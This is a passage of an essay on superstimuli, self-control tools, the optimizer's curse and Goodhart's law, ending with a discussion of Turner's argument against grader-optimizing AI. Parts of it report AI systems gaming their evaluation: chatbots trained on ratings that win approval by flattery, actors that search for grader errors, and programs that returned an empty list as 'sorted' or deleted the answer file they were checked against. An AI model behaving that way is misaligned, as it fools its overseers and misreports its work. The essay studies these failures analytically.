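Home cooking provides milder examples. Someone making fudge can taste the mixture, add butter or salt, and taste it again. She is searching for the bliss point as Moskowitz did, but with one taster and a few batches. If she wanted good fudge and enjoyed what she made, she has not misjudged anything, even though fudge contains far more sugar than most fruit. But if she planned to eat two pieces and ate the whole tray, she misjudged how much she would eat with the fudge in the house, though her sense of taste may have been accurate.

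A home still can turn wine into a drink three or four times as strong. Making plum brandy for a daughter's wedding may be right by any standard, but a man who makes it to get through each evening may wish he didn't need it, even if it has exactly the effect he wants. One reader of *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* commented that distilled liquor has led to several generations of serious abuse wherever people introduced it. The reader gave no data, and traders sold much of that liquor, so the history doesn't show what people would have done if they had only their own stills.

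Other readers of the essay described planned binges. One keeps food within easy reach during marathon gaming sessions, and once skipped a midterm exam to play *Final Fantasy X* but talked their way into passing the course. The reader has no regrets, so skipping the exam was not an error by their own considered judgment, but it was a gamble with their welfare that happened to turn out well. People whose binges ended worse are probably less willing to describe them.

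A planned binge can also last longer than intended. Someone who takes Friday off for a new game and stops on Sunday night, as planned, has had the weekend they wanted. But if they are still playing on Tuesday, they misjudged their own behavior when they made the plan.

### People who foresee their weakness

Economists say that people have a self-control problem if they consume more of something today than they would have chosen in advance. They call someone who foresees this "sophisticated" and someone who expects to stick to the plan "naive". Many people are in between, and expect to give in sometimes, but less often than they actually do.

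Only people who expect to give in to temptation have a reason to restrict themselves. John explains in *When Commitment Fails* that people who recognize their own inconsistency will pay for commitment devices, which remove tempting options from their later choices. In lecture slides, the economist David Laibson (2018) writes that naive people, who don't foresee their inconsistency, prefer freedom and won't bind themselves unless they get something in return. His examples of commitment include promising three colleagues $1,000 each if a draft isn't finished by Friday night, and deleting a distracting app. He also lists, with a question mark, buying a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon. The doubt is reasonable because the buyer may want only a pint.

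Signing up for a commitment device does not prove that someone foresees their weakness. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered contracts for going to the gym in an experiment with 1,248 people. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But some of the demand came from mistaken beliefs and from people being unsure what the contract was worth to them. Better evidence would be people still using a restriction week after week when they could easily drop it.

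### The phone-limit experiment

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, collected evidence of this kind from 1,933 American adults between March and July 2020. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants all had Android phones and installed an app, Phone Dashboard, that recorded their phone use. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

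They randomly gave 60 per cent of participants a feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise it mid-session. When people reached a limit, the app closed. Some could extend their time at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend it at all. About 4 per cent permanently opted out of the limits. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, although the surveys encouraged people to choose limits that matched the screen time they considered ideal.

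| Result for people offered limits | |
|---|---|
| Set a limit below their usual use at some point | 89% |
| Still had one in the final three weeks | 78% |
| Cut in daily use if they had kept to their limits, all apps | 53 minutes |
| Actual cut in daily use of the six apps | 22 minutes (16%) |
| Daily time that moved to other apps on the phone | 12 minutes |
| Average price they would pay to keep the feature for three weeks | $4.20 |

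In the final week, six weeks after the last survey, people with the feature still used the six apps for 19 minutes a day less than people without it. Novelty or a wish to please the researchers is therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction. People who reported more addictive behaviour tended to set stricter limits.

The table also shows that people set limits that would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day, but extended them so often that the actual cut was less than half of that. About half of the time they saved on the six apps went to other apps, and they reported spending about 4 minutes a day more on the six apps on other devices. Their total screen time therefore fell by much less than 22 minutes a day. But someone who switched from Facebook to a podcast may have done what she intended.

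The researchers also tested whether people could predict their own use. They told participants how much time they had recently spent on the six apps, asked them to predict their use over the next three weeks, and offered a reward for accuracy. Participants without limits or other incentives still underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent, so they were a little naive but anticipated most of their use.

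### How much use comes from weak self-control

In a separate part of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less. Using an app less therefore seems to weaken the habit of using it.

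The researchers combined these results in a model. In it, temptation makes an hour on the apps seem more valuable when it arrives than it did in advance. Leaving habit aside, daily use in hours is:

planned use = *a*/*b*

predicted use = (*a* + *g*)/*b*

actual use = (*a* + *t*)/*b*

Here *a* is the value of the first moments of use, in dollars per hour, and *b* is how fast that value falls with more use. Temptation adds *t*, and *g* is how much temptation the person expects, which is 0 for a fully naive person and *t* for a fully sophisticated one. The estimates were 2.68 for *b*, $1.09 an hour for *t* and about $0.82 for *g*. Temptation therefore added about 24 minutes a day to people's use, of which they foresaw about 18.

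Habit makes the effect larger. By the researchers' estimates, each minute of daily use eventually creates enough habit to add another 0.49 minutes, so in the long run:

extra use = 24.3 + 0.49 × extra use

This gives 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of the time people spent on the six apps. The claim that self-control problems cause almost a third of social media use comes from this figure.

The 31 per cent estimate is less certain than the 16 per cent fall, which the experiment measured directly. If habits worked as the model assumes, people with limits would have found it easier to stay off the apps as the weeks passed, and their use would have been about 41 minutes a day lower by the final three weeks. Instead, the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently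 to limits than to payments. The 31 per cent estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but people were extending them.

The amount of overuse also varies widely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper based on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. On average, temptation added 24 minutes a day, and that time was worth about 55 cents an hour less to people than the alternatives, a small loss of about 22 cents a day. As the paper points out, people can overuse something worth using, so each platform may still benefit its users overall.

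Most people in the sample were not trying to limit themselves before the experiment. In the first survey, 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount, and only about 5 per cent already used an app to limit their use. The researchers excluded that 5 per cent, who may have included some of the people best at foreseeing the problem. The results are six years old, and short videos have since become far more popular.

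### Why a limit may fail

According to Allcott and colleagues, people still rarely use the limits built into their phones, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. Most built-in limits, including Apple's and Google's, also let users override them immediately, while they are as tempted as they were before the limit appeared.

A limit that nobody can override also blocks people who have a good reason to continue. Someone who needs a message on Instagram to find a party may delete the limiting app. If she only had to wait two minutes, she could still read the message, but a wish to keep scrolling might pass. Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen therefore make people pause before opening an app. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay got the same kind of delay by accident from a very slow computer. Games took so long to load that the reader gave them up, but for a while the reader complained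 about games on forums instead.

How low the limit is matters too. *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes short experiments in which people who set their own limits spent more time on the activity than people without limits. Very low limits, such as 15 seconds on Pinterest during a five-minute task, did not have this effect. Perhaps people treat a generous limit as permission to use all the time it allows. Most Phone Dashboard users set limits below their usual use, which may be why their limits worked.

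Some commitments work only if other people make them too. Parents who sign the American pledge "Wait Until 8th" promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. The pledge takes effect once ten families with children in the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. Allcott and colleagues report that more than 145,000 families have joined. Even parents with excellent self-control may need the pledge to avoid the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

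### Casino bans and appetite drugs

A gambler who joins a self-exclusion scheme asks casinos or gambling websites to turn him away for a fixed period, often six months or more. Unlike most phone limits, the ban usually stays in force even if he changes his mind that evening. Joining is strong evidence of his considered judgment, because he gives up something he knows he will want. It is weaker evidence that the ban works, because people often join after a heavy loss, when they might have cut down anyway, and a determined gambler can usually find a casino or website outside the scheme.

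Drugs such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) reduce appetite by imitating a gut hormone. Many people who take them say they also think about food much less. Unlike a phone limit, which restricts access without changing the desire, these drugs make food less appealing. They also replace dozens of daily refusals with a single decision, often to take a weekly injection. One early reader of Yudkowsky's essay wanted to strengthen people's "second order desires" (desires about what to want), and thought this would probably take software that acted as an artificial conscience. Appetite drugs instead weaken the cravings that conflict with those desires.

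People take these drugs for many reasons, including diabetes, so a prescription does not show that someone regards their past eating as a mistake. The clearest cases are people who value being free of cravings for its own sake. Like unwilling addicts, they presumably wanted the biscuits before and wished they didn't. Stopping the drug does not show that someone wants the cravings back, since they may dread them but be unable to afford the drug or tolerate the nausea.

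### Whether self-control tools are enough

In his essay, Yudkowsky asks why people don't simply say no to superstimuli. One reader replied that people who find candy bars too tempting can choose to work somewhere without a candy machine. Economists had modelled many such situations, the reader wrote, and kept concluding that self-control mechanisms are "good enough", unless people underestimate their self-control problems. Someone addressed the reader as "Robin" in a reply, so this was probably the economist Robin Hanson, who ran the blog where the essay first appeared.

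The phone experiment shows that people underestimate the problem, by about a quarter if we measure it by temptation. Allcott and colleagues calculated that people's use would hardly change if they stopped making this error. The exception could still matter, because the people in this calculation have no commitment devices. In its main version, they also consider only the present when they decide what to do, so a better forecast could not affect their use. The calculation leaves out what was presumably Hanson's concern, that people who underestimate temptation won't look for tools at all.

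Before the experiment, only 5 per cent of people used a limiting app, but 89 per cent set a binding limit once the researchers offered one and guided them through it. A forecasting error of 6 minutes a day seems too small to explain this gap. People may not have known that good tools existed, or the existing ones may have been poor, and either could explain more of it. So could the size of the loss, since ignoring a problem that costs 22 cents a day is quite sensible. In *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?*, by Avery, Giuntella and Jiao, students also wanted commitment devices to help them sleep more and only partly foresaw how they would behave, so the pattern is not limited to phones.

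Hanson's claim therefore holds up fairly well for people with a mild problem and a tool that suits them. Most participants set limits on the tempting apps and kept at least some of those limits for months. This gives some support to the idea that reflective agents avoid inputs that fool them. But the limits removed only part of the use that participants wanted to avoid, even though participants foresaw most of their self-control problems.

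Foresight is also not enough for people with the most severe problems. Another reader asked whether the many addictions that make people deeply unhappy are evidence that we underestimate temptation. Some addicts probably did underestimate it at the start, when avoiding the drug or the casino would have been easiest. By the time they understand the danger, they may need a restriction they can't undo, and few people will agree to one for something they also use for good reasons, such as a phone or a pain-relieving implant. The woman with the dial knew she had a problem and persuaded others to limit her access. A twenty-minute delay would not have helped her, because she still wanted the device back after going without it for a while.

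## How outside optimization differs from a person's own planning

The danger can't simply be that somebody else does the choosing. The woman with the dial chose every setting herself, and this harmed her more than snacks or social media harm most people. Companies often search on their customers' behalf and find something the customers are glad to have.

The table compares the main cases so far, along with two examples of planning that usually goes well.

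| Case | Who selects the input | What the search selects for | Variants tried | Feedback | Can the evaluator adapt? | Standard by which the response is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model eggs and beaks | Experimenters | Information about gulls | About 200 eggs, 7 thicknesses of rod | Retrieving and pecking | Yes, chicks learn quickly | Fitness |
| Cuckoo's begging call | Natural selection | Survival of cuckoos | Countless chicks over many generations | Food from the hosts | Slowly, as hosts evolve defences | Fitness |
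| Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper | A company | Liking, then low cost | 61 formulas | Ratings after a sip | Partly, people tire of strong flavours | Welfare, for people who drink too much |
| Slot machines | Makers and casinos | Money lost per player | Many games over decades | Real bets over whole sessions | Partly, an explanation reduces some errors | Considered judgment, for players who misjudge the cost or regret playing |
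| Ranked feeds | Software and the company that tunes it | Engagement | Hundreds or thousands of posts per visit | Views, likes and replies | Partly, users set limits or quit | Considered judgment |
| Chatbots trained on ratings | A training algorithm | Approval | Very many replies | Ratings given before the consequences arrive | Little, it doesn't help to know an AI wrote the reply | Considered judgment |
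| Electrode with a dial | The patient | Sensation | Settings of one dial | Immediate sensation | No sign of it | Welfare |
| Home-made fudge | The cook | Her own enjoyment | A few batches | Tasting, and how she feels later | Yes | Usually none |
| A free afternoon | The person | A good afternoon | About three | Imagination, then the afternoon itself | Yes | Considered judgment, if she misses a better one |

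A person can sometimes try as many variants as an outside optimizer does. A keen cook might make more than 61 batches of fudge in her life. A more consistent difference is that the cook gets the stomach ache from her own fudge, while a casino doesn't bear the loss when a gambler loses the rent money. Learning from experience also helps people less when the optimizer learns too. When someone tires of one kind of post, for example, the feed soon shows them another.

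### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a woman is choosing between three restaurants that, unknown to her, are equally good. She rates each one from its menu and reviews. Her ratings are right on average, but each contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. She picks the restaurant with the highest rating, which is probably one she has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) calculates that she overrates her choice by 0.85 points on average.

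*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that if a person's ratings are right on average, her rating of the top-rated option is, on average, either too high or exactly right. Call the top-rated option W and the truly best option B. W's rating is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so she overrates W by at least as much as she overrates B. Her error about B averages zero, because B was the best option before she rated anything. Her error about W must therefore average zero or more.

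As Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*, the curse makes her estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make her choose badly. She will be a little disappointed by her dinner, but she would have been no better off at either of the other restaurants.

Real restaurants differ in quality. Suppose their true values also follow a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that value varies as much as error.

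| Options compared | Overrating of the winner, if all options are equally good | True value of the winner, if options vary | Overrating of the winner, if options vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

A restaurant can get a high rating because it is good or because she has misjudged it. Since value and error vary equally here, each accounts for half of the winning rating on average. More generally, if value has variance *a* and error is independent of it with variance *b*, value accounts for a share of *a*/(*a* + *b*). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows this for very high ratings.

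Wide search therefore helps, as long as nobody has tampered with the options. If she could compare a million restaurants, she would expect her choice to be worth 6.88 points, but it would be worth 3.44. The restaurant would still be very good, though well below her expectation. She could avoid the disappointment by halving every rating. This applies a remedy that Muehlhauser takes from Smith and Winkler in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which is to combine each rating with what is already known about how good such options tend to be.

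The curse is weaker when the options are far apart. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, she overrates her choice by 0.54 and picks the best one 73 per cent of the time. With options worth −2, 0 and 2, she overrates it by 0.21 and picks the best one 92 per cent of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error that had made the curse look much weaker in the original paper. Errors shared by the options also tend to weaken the curse. If she is hungry, she may overrate all three restaurants, but this doesn't change their order.

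But she can make a worse choice if some of her ratings are less reliable than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay invented a game with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labelled as containing 50 coins. The other nine each contained 45, but their labels were unreliable and ranged from 36 to 60. The box labelled 60 looked best, but someone who understood how unreliable those labels were would take the box with 50. A seller who wanted to get rid of 45-coin boxes would put out as many with unreliable labels as possible.

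### When somebody else does the searching

If a restaurant guide searches a million restaurants and sends the woman to the one she would rate highest, the figures are the same as if she had searched them herself. She gains 3.44 points of real value that she could never have found alone. If an outsider instead picks the restaurant whose lighting, music and menu design mislead her most, regardless of the food, she will overrate it by 4.86 points, and its real value will be 0 on average, the same as a random restaurant's.

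Most sellers fall somewhere between these two. They want a high rating, but giving the customer real value may cost them money. Here is a toy version in which *c* is what it costs the seller to supply one point of true value, and the seller keeps whichever option scores highest:

seller's score = customer's rating − *c* × true value

When the seller searches a million options, the winner's average value and overrating are:

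true value = 4.86 × (1 − *c*)/√(1 + (1 − *c*)²)

overrating = 4.86/√(1 + (1 − *c*)²)

| Cost of supplying value (*c*) | True value to the customer | Overrating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 4.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.86 |
| 1.5 | −2.17 | 4.35 |

In the last row, the customer thinks the product is 2.17 points better than average, but it is 2.17 points worse. Dr Pepper probably belongs near the top of the table, since a recipe that people like more doesn't necessarily cost more to make. Slot machines are nearer the bottom, because every dollar a machine returns to the player comes out of the casino's takings.

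Wider search helps the customer in the first two rows and hurts her in the last. With only three options and a cost of 1.5, she would lose 0.38 points instead of 2.17.

### Errors that can be enormous

All of this assumes that errors follow a bell curve, where large errors are extremely rare. An error above 5 is less than a hundredth as common as one above 4. An option rated 8 could have a value of 4 and an error of 4, or a value of 0 and an error of 8, but the first is about 9 million times as likely. A very high rating is therefore good evidence of high value.

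Some quantities have heavy tails, which means that extreme cases are much less rare than under a bell curve. If value still follows a bell curve but doubling a large error makes it only 16 times rarer, a rating of 8 is about 190 times as likely to come from a value of 0 and an error of 8 as from a value of 4 and an error of 4. A very high rating is then mostly evidence of a large error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about accepting only options rated above a rising threshold, when rating errors are independent of true value. If the errors have a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted options rises without limit. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the accepted options end up no better on average than an option picked at random. A little selection can still help in the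 second case, as in an example from Thomas and Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic* where value rises at first and then falls back.

One reader of that post objected that getting nothing from a search is not a catastrophe. The result can be worse than random only if error and value are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors mostly affect the least valuable options, and harder selection drives value towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimization goes from useless to harmful as the errors' tail gets heavier. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's case, though, value falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter, so the harm depends on how the errors relate to value as well as on how large they can get.

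Greater accuracy can also lead to worse choices. A comment on Thomas and Kwa's post describes a hypothetical judge who makes large errors about ordinary options and none about very good or very bad ones. If she searches widely enough, nearly all of her top-rated options will be ordinary ones she has overrated, because she never overrates the excellent ones.

Nobody seems to have measured the tails of human judgment. Kwa and colleagues examined two of the scoring programs that developers use to train chatbots, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. Taste also seems fairly safe, since people's liking for sugar peaks at a bliss point instead of rising forever. The electrode is a more worrying example, perhaps because it bypassed the senses that usually limit how strong a sensation can be. Error and value can be related by chance, but a company can also create the relationship by replacing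 an expensive ingredient with a cheap one and adding flavouring to hide the change.

### Goodhart's law and exploitation

These results are versions of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways this can happen:

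- Regressional: choosing a high score also chooses error, as in the optimizer's curse.
- Extremal: the search reaches options unlike any for which the score was a good guide, such as an egg bigger than any gull could lay.
- Causal: someone changes the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. The woman with the dial did something similar.
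- Adversarial: somebody with different goals takes advantage of the way the chooser chooses.

A shop illustrates their model of the adversarial kind. A customer picks goods by how good they seem, which is their value plus the effect of their packaging. The shopkeeper knows this and stocks the goods with the highest profit multiplied by packaging effect. Across the whole warehouse, this score is a poor guide to profit, because a loss-making item in ugly packaging also scores highly (a negative number times a negative number is positive). But the customer leaves the ugly items on the shelf and buys the attractively packaged, profitable ones, so her own choice completes the shopkeeper's search for profit.

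A shopper may compare the goods on a shelf as carefully as she would anywhere else. But a person's planning can be entirely her own and still serve someone else's ends if they chose the options she has to work with.

David Manheim uses the idea of adversarial Goodhart to distinguish addiction from exploitation. Someone who decides to try heroin and gets hooked is addicted, while a dealer who gives an unsuspecting child a free sample is exploiting the child. Both users may behave identically once they are hooked, so the difference lies in how they got there. Manheim thinks people who go wrong on their own are usually fairly safe, because their ability to optimize is limited, nobody is urging them into further errors, and noticing what is happening may be enough.

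This seems right about people who stay up too late reading old blog posts, but it is less convincing as a general rule. The woman with the dial noticed what was happening, and it didn't save her. People can also talk themselves into a mistaken ideology that nobody is promoting. And computer programs that search with no adversary can do very badly by their designers' standards. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites one program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted, and another that deleted the file containing the answers it was supposed to match.

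### Competition without malice

The dealer in Manheim's example knows what he is doing, but the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that exploitation doesn't need anyone like him. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they imagine that people have two sets of tastes, one for what would really make their lives better and another that belongs to a "monkey-on-the-shoulder" and often determines what they buy. As in Yudkowsky's argument about sellers, competition ensures that somebody will cater to the monkey's tastes.

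In an interview, Shiller said that he and Akerlof did not want to portray sellers as evil (Craft (2015), *How companies prey on your weaknesses*). Sellers experiment until something works. One of their book's main examples is Cinnabon, which sells iced cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls where people can smell them. Akerlof and Shiller write that if Cinnabon hadn't done this, someone else would have had a similar idea, because "the free-market system exploits our weaknesses automatically".

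Akerlof gave another example in an interview with the IMF (2015). Investors relied on agencies to rate the safety of bonds. As the financial industry became more competitive, agencies that gave low ratings lost business, but investors kept trusting the ratings. Agencies therefore systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities, and when investors discovered this, the market crashed.

In a review for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling objects that many of the banks that created these securities also kept some, which suggests that they were deceiving themselves rather than their customers. This is a good objection to calling the banks fraudsters, but it supports the idea that exploitation doesn't require intent.

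Kling's more serious objection is that the book offers no way to tell a seller who satisfies a want from one who manipulates it. Nobody mistakes a cinnamon roll for a healthy food, most people walk past the shop without buying one, and every bakery needs a location. If the only evidence of manipulation is that an economist disapproves of the purchase, Kling is right to be unimpressed. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, adds that if people regret so many purchases, entrepreneurs can make money by protecting them. Some do, but this can take a long time. In the phone-limit experiment, hardly anyone was already using a limiting app, even though most people set limits once the researchers offered them.

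### Where to draw the line

Answering Kling's objection requires a test that works on hard cases such as loot boxes, which are packages of video game items that players buy without knowing what is inside.

People with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes. In a survey of 7,422 gamers, *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) found that loot box spending and the severity of problem gambling shared about 5 per cent of their variation, compared with 0.4 per cent for other in-game purchases. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* reports that problem gamblers spent significantly less on *Heroes of the Storm* after the game dropped loot boxes, although this result did not appear in every analysis. It remains unclear whether loot boxes worsen gambling problems or mainly attract people who already have them, according to *Loot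 box spending is associated with greater distress*.

Who carries out the search is a poor test for telling outside optimization from a person's own planning. A friend who has eaten at fifty local restaurants and honestly recommends the one he thinks you will like best is an outside optimizer by the definition used so far, since he selects an input for its effect on your judgment, but he is also doing you a favour. The test makes the opposite mistake with the dial, which it would count as the patient's own planning because she did the searching herself.

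Intention is a better test for the friend and for the dealer with his free sample. It fails for the cuckoo, which has no idea why it begs the way it does, and for a social media company that sincerely mistakes time on the site for enjoyment. Hendlin argues in *I Am a Fake Loop* (2018) that most advertising resembles mimicry in nature, which spreads because it works and not because any animal decided to deceive. That is too generous to the slot machine designer who told Schüll that positive reinforcement hides loss, but it may well describe most people who work in marketing. Intention matters a great deal when deciding whom to blame, but it is less useful for predicting whether a product will mislead its buyers, because a company that keeps whatever sells can arrive at the same product whether or not it means to mislead them.

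Companies usually test more variants than their customers do, but you can't tell from the amount of search whether it will help or harm someone. More search only increases whichever effect the search already has. A man who adjusts his chilli recipe every week for twenty years, purely for his own pleasure, will try about a thousand versions, far more than went into Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper. If his taste is as reliable as the woman's restaurant ratings, the best version will be worth 2.29 points more than his average one, and the result is simply very good chilli. A casino, by contrast, could hurt its customers with the first machine it tried.

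The last difference is what the search selects for, which becomes clear when a highly rated option turns out to be overrated. If your friend learns that the restaurant gave you food poisoning, he stops recommending it. The man with the chilli drops a version that tastes wonderful but keeps him awake all night. Both use ratings as a guide to something else. A casino that learns that players overestimate their wins has no commercial reason to change the machine, because it still earns just as much. The results from *Heroes of the Storm* suggest that a company would lose some of its problem gamblers' money by dropping loot boxes, so a search for revenue will tend to keep loot boxes whether or not players regret buying them.

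The aim of the search also matters when a user has configured her own feed. Suppose a woman chooses every account she follows and blocks several topics. If the app shows her the newest posts first, the ordering is not designed to exploit her weaknesses, although the people who write the posts may be trying to. If the app ranks the same posts by predicted engagement, it still selects whatever keeps her there, and her settings only limit which posts it can choose from. Changing the aim would require a ranking that gives less weight to posts she later says she regrets reading.

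This test partly answers Kling. The test is whether a company would change or withdraw a product if it learned that its customers, on reflection, wished they hadn't bought it, so the result doesn't depend on whether an economist approves of cinnamon rolls. Outsiders can sometimes observe this, for example when a company surveys customers about regret and ignores the results. But companies rarely publish such surveys, and most have mixed aims. A games company may want both happy players and revenue, and may give up some of one for the other.

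Failing the test also doesn't prove that customers are worse off for buying the product. Cadbury would probably have kept a popular recipe even if people drank too much of it, but its customers still got a drink they enjoyed, because a recipe that scores well with tasters usually is enjoyable. The aim of the search determines whether anyone corrects an error after discovering it. The harm the error does in the meantime depends on how large the error can be and whether real value is expensive to supply.

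Regulators can protect people without changing a company's aim. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would stop games from selling loot boxes to players under 18 (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and it is unclear how many games it would cover. A leaked draft also let players of any age switch loot boxes off (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026, *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes*). If the final law includes this, an adult who knows he has trouble resisting loot boxes could switch them off once instead of having to refuse every offer.

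Classifying optimization by its aim doesn't separate outside optimization from a person's own planning. The honest friend belongs with the man with the chilli, and on her worst days the woman with the dial belonged with the casino, because she kept whatever produced the strongest sensation. The two distinctions still tend to coincide, since people have to live with the results of their own choices and companies mostly don't. That advantage shrinks when the results take years to arrive. A man who distils plum brandy to get through each evening judges every batch by how he feels that night, so the damage to his liver doesn't affect the recipe, just as a gambler's trouble paying rent doesn't affect the design of a slot machine.

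## Which of the two the grader-optimization argument concerns

The man with the plum brandy and the gambler with the rent money both keep choosing something they overrate, but the man makes his own brandy, while someone else designed the gambler's machine. Turner's argument against building grader-optimizers concerns what an agent searches for when it plans, so the two cases are relevant to different steps of that argument.

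| Step in the argument | Cases that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Graders make errors that a wide enough search can find. | Gull eggs, disguised losses, flattering chatbots |
| An actor that aims at a high grade will search for those errors. | The adversary in the game with two squares, chatbots trained on ratings |
| An agent that values the thing itself will not. | A cook who drops a recipe that makes her ill, people who set phone limits |
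| People are mostly agents of this kind, so such agents can exist. | Phone limits and casino bans in favour, the woman with the dial against |

Most of the evidence for the claims about graders and the actors that aim at them comes from products. In Turner's parable of the two children, the customer corresponds to the mother, whose judgment can be fooled, and the company, as the actor, corresponds to the evaluation-child. A slot machine that leaves a player remembering wins she never had shows what happens to a human grader when someone else searches for high ratings from her, but it doesn't show that she is trying to get high ratings from her own judgment. Products would count against Turner's view of people only if people aimed such searches at themselves.

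### What each step requires

Turner limits his claim about graders to plans that people could not have specified themselves, which are the ones they would want a clever machine for. He added this limit after agreeing with a reader that nothing can fool a grader that gives one point for sitting in a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and no points for anything else. If the actor can choose from only a few actions, he expects the problem to be "pretty tame". If it can propose almost anything, he is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates from 2022 and are not based on experiments.

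In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner also thinks the difficulty has little to do with how complicated the goal is. Nobody can write a safe grader for human values, but nobody has managed to write one for simpler goals either, such as making diamonds or moving a strawberry onto a plate. He takes this as a sign that the obstacle is the grading itself.

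The claim that an agent with ordinary values will not hunt for its own errors depends on the agent being able to reason about its own thinking. Suppose an AI system wants diamonds. It could look for better ways of making them, or it could consider every plan it can conceive of and choose the one that seems to produce the most. If it knows that its judgment has flaws, it can predict before it starts that the exhaustive search would turn up a plan that only looks wonderful and would produce few diamonds. It then has the same reason to avoid that search as to avoid a bad furnace. Charles Foster, who commented on Turner's essays, observed that an agent that takes the top-rated of all plans asks what would happen if it carried out a given plan, but never what would happen if it generated plans by a given method.

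This protection is limited by how well the agent knows its own flaws. People in the phone-limit experiment foresaw about three quarters of the temptation they would face, which was enough for most of them to set limits but not to keep to them.

### Two men called Bill

Turner illustrates the distinction with a short quiz. In the first scenario, Bill finds his workshop windows broken and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, spends a few more seconds considering other ideas to avoid rushing, and decides that looking for other explanations for the loss would waste time. He rates options throughout, but he wants the diamonds back. In the second scenario, Bill lies on his bed and wants only to believe that he has diamonds. As a boy, he could trick himself by imagining plans that led to diamonds. When he was older, he studied psychology and neuroscience to find better ways to delude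 himself. Turner considers only the second Bill a grader-optimizer.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked what is wrong with wanting to believe that you have diamonds. The goal seems coherent, and a man who had it might even guard against his own mistakes, for example by checking whether electrodes in his brain would give the satisfaction to somebody else. Shah is right that a Bill with this goal makes no error by his own considered judgment. He fails only by the standard of somebody who was relying on him for diamonds. Turner accepted that he meant this standard, and it is a reasonable one for a person deciding what kind of AI system to build.

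Most of the people in the earlier cases resemble the Bill in the workshop. The cook wants good fudge, and a gambler who misremembers his wins still wants money or an absorbing hour. A commenter asked whether someone who searches very widely for good plans eventually becomes a grader-optimizer. Turner suggested a further test, which is whether the person would strongly want to be given the plan they would rate highest of all, so that they could carry it out. The reader who avoided *World of Warcraft* for fear of addiction clearly would not, and so is not a grader-optimizer by this test.

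The woman with the dial comes closest to the Bill on the bed. It is hard to tell whether she wanted a high rating or something she valued, because the two are nearly the same in the case of pleasure. But on the days when she asked other people to lock the device away, she was not acting like someone who wanted only the sensation. The man who drinks his own brandy to get through the evening is a milder case. He changes how his life feels without changing the life itself, but presumably he also goes to work and looks after his daughter.

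People do sometimes search for things that their own evaluators will rate highly. A grader-optimizer, in Turner's sense, has little or no other aim, and few people fit that description for long. The human example therefore supports the claim that agents other than grader-optimizers can exist, which is all the argument requires of it. It is not evidence that such agents are safe from their own searches.

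### What Turner concedes

Turner concedes that agents with good values can be fooled. If someone controlled what the value-child saw and wanted him to work less, Turner would expect "his lines of thought to hit upon adversarial inputs". The boy would then be like the players in the game with two squares, who drew sensible conclusions from rewards that an adversary had timed to mislead them. This concession covers most of what companies do to their customers, so evidence that products fool people is consistent with the argument.

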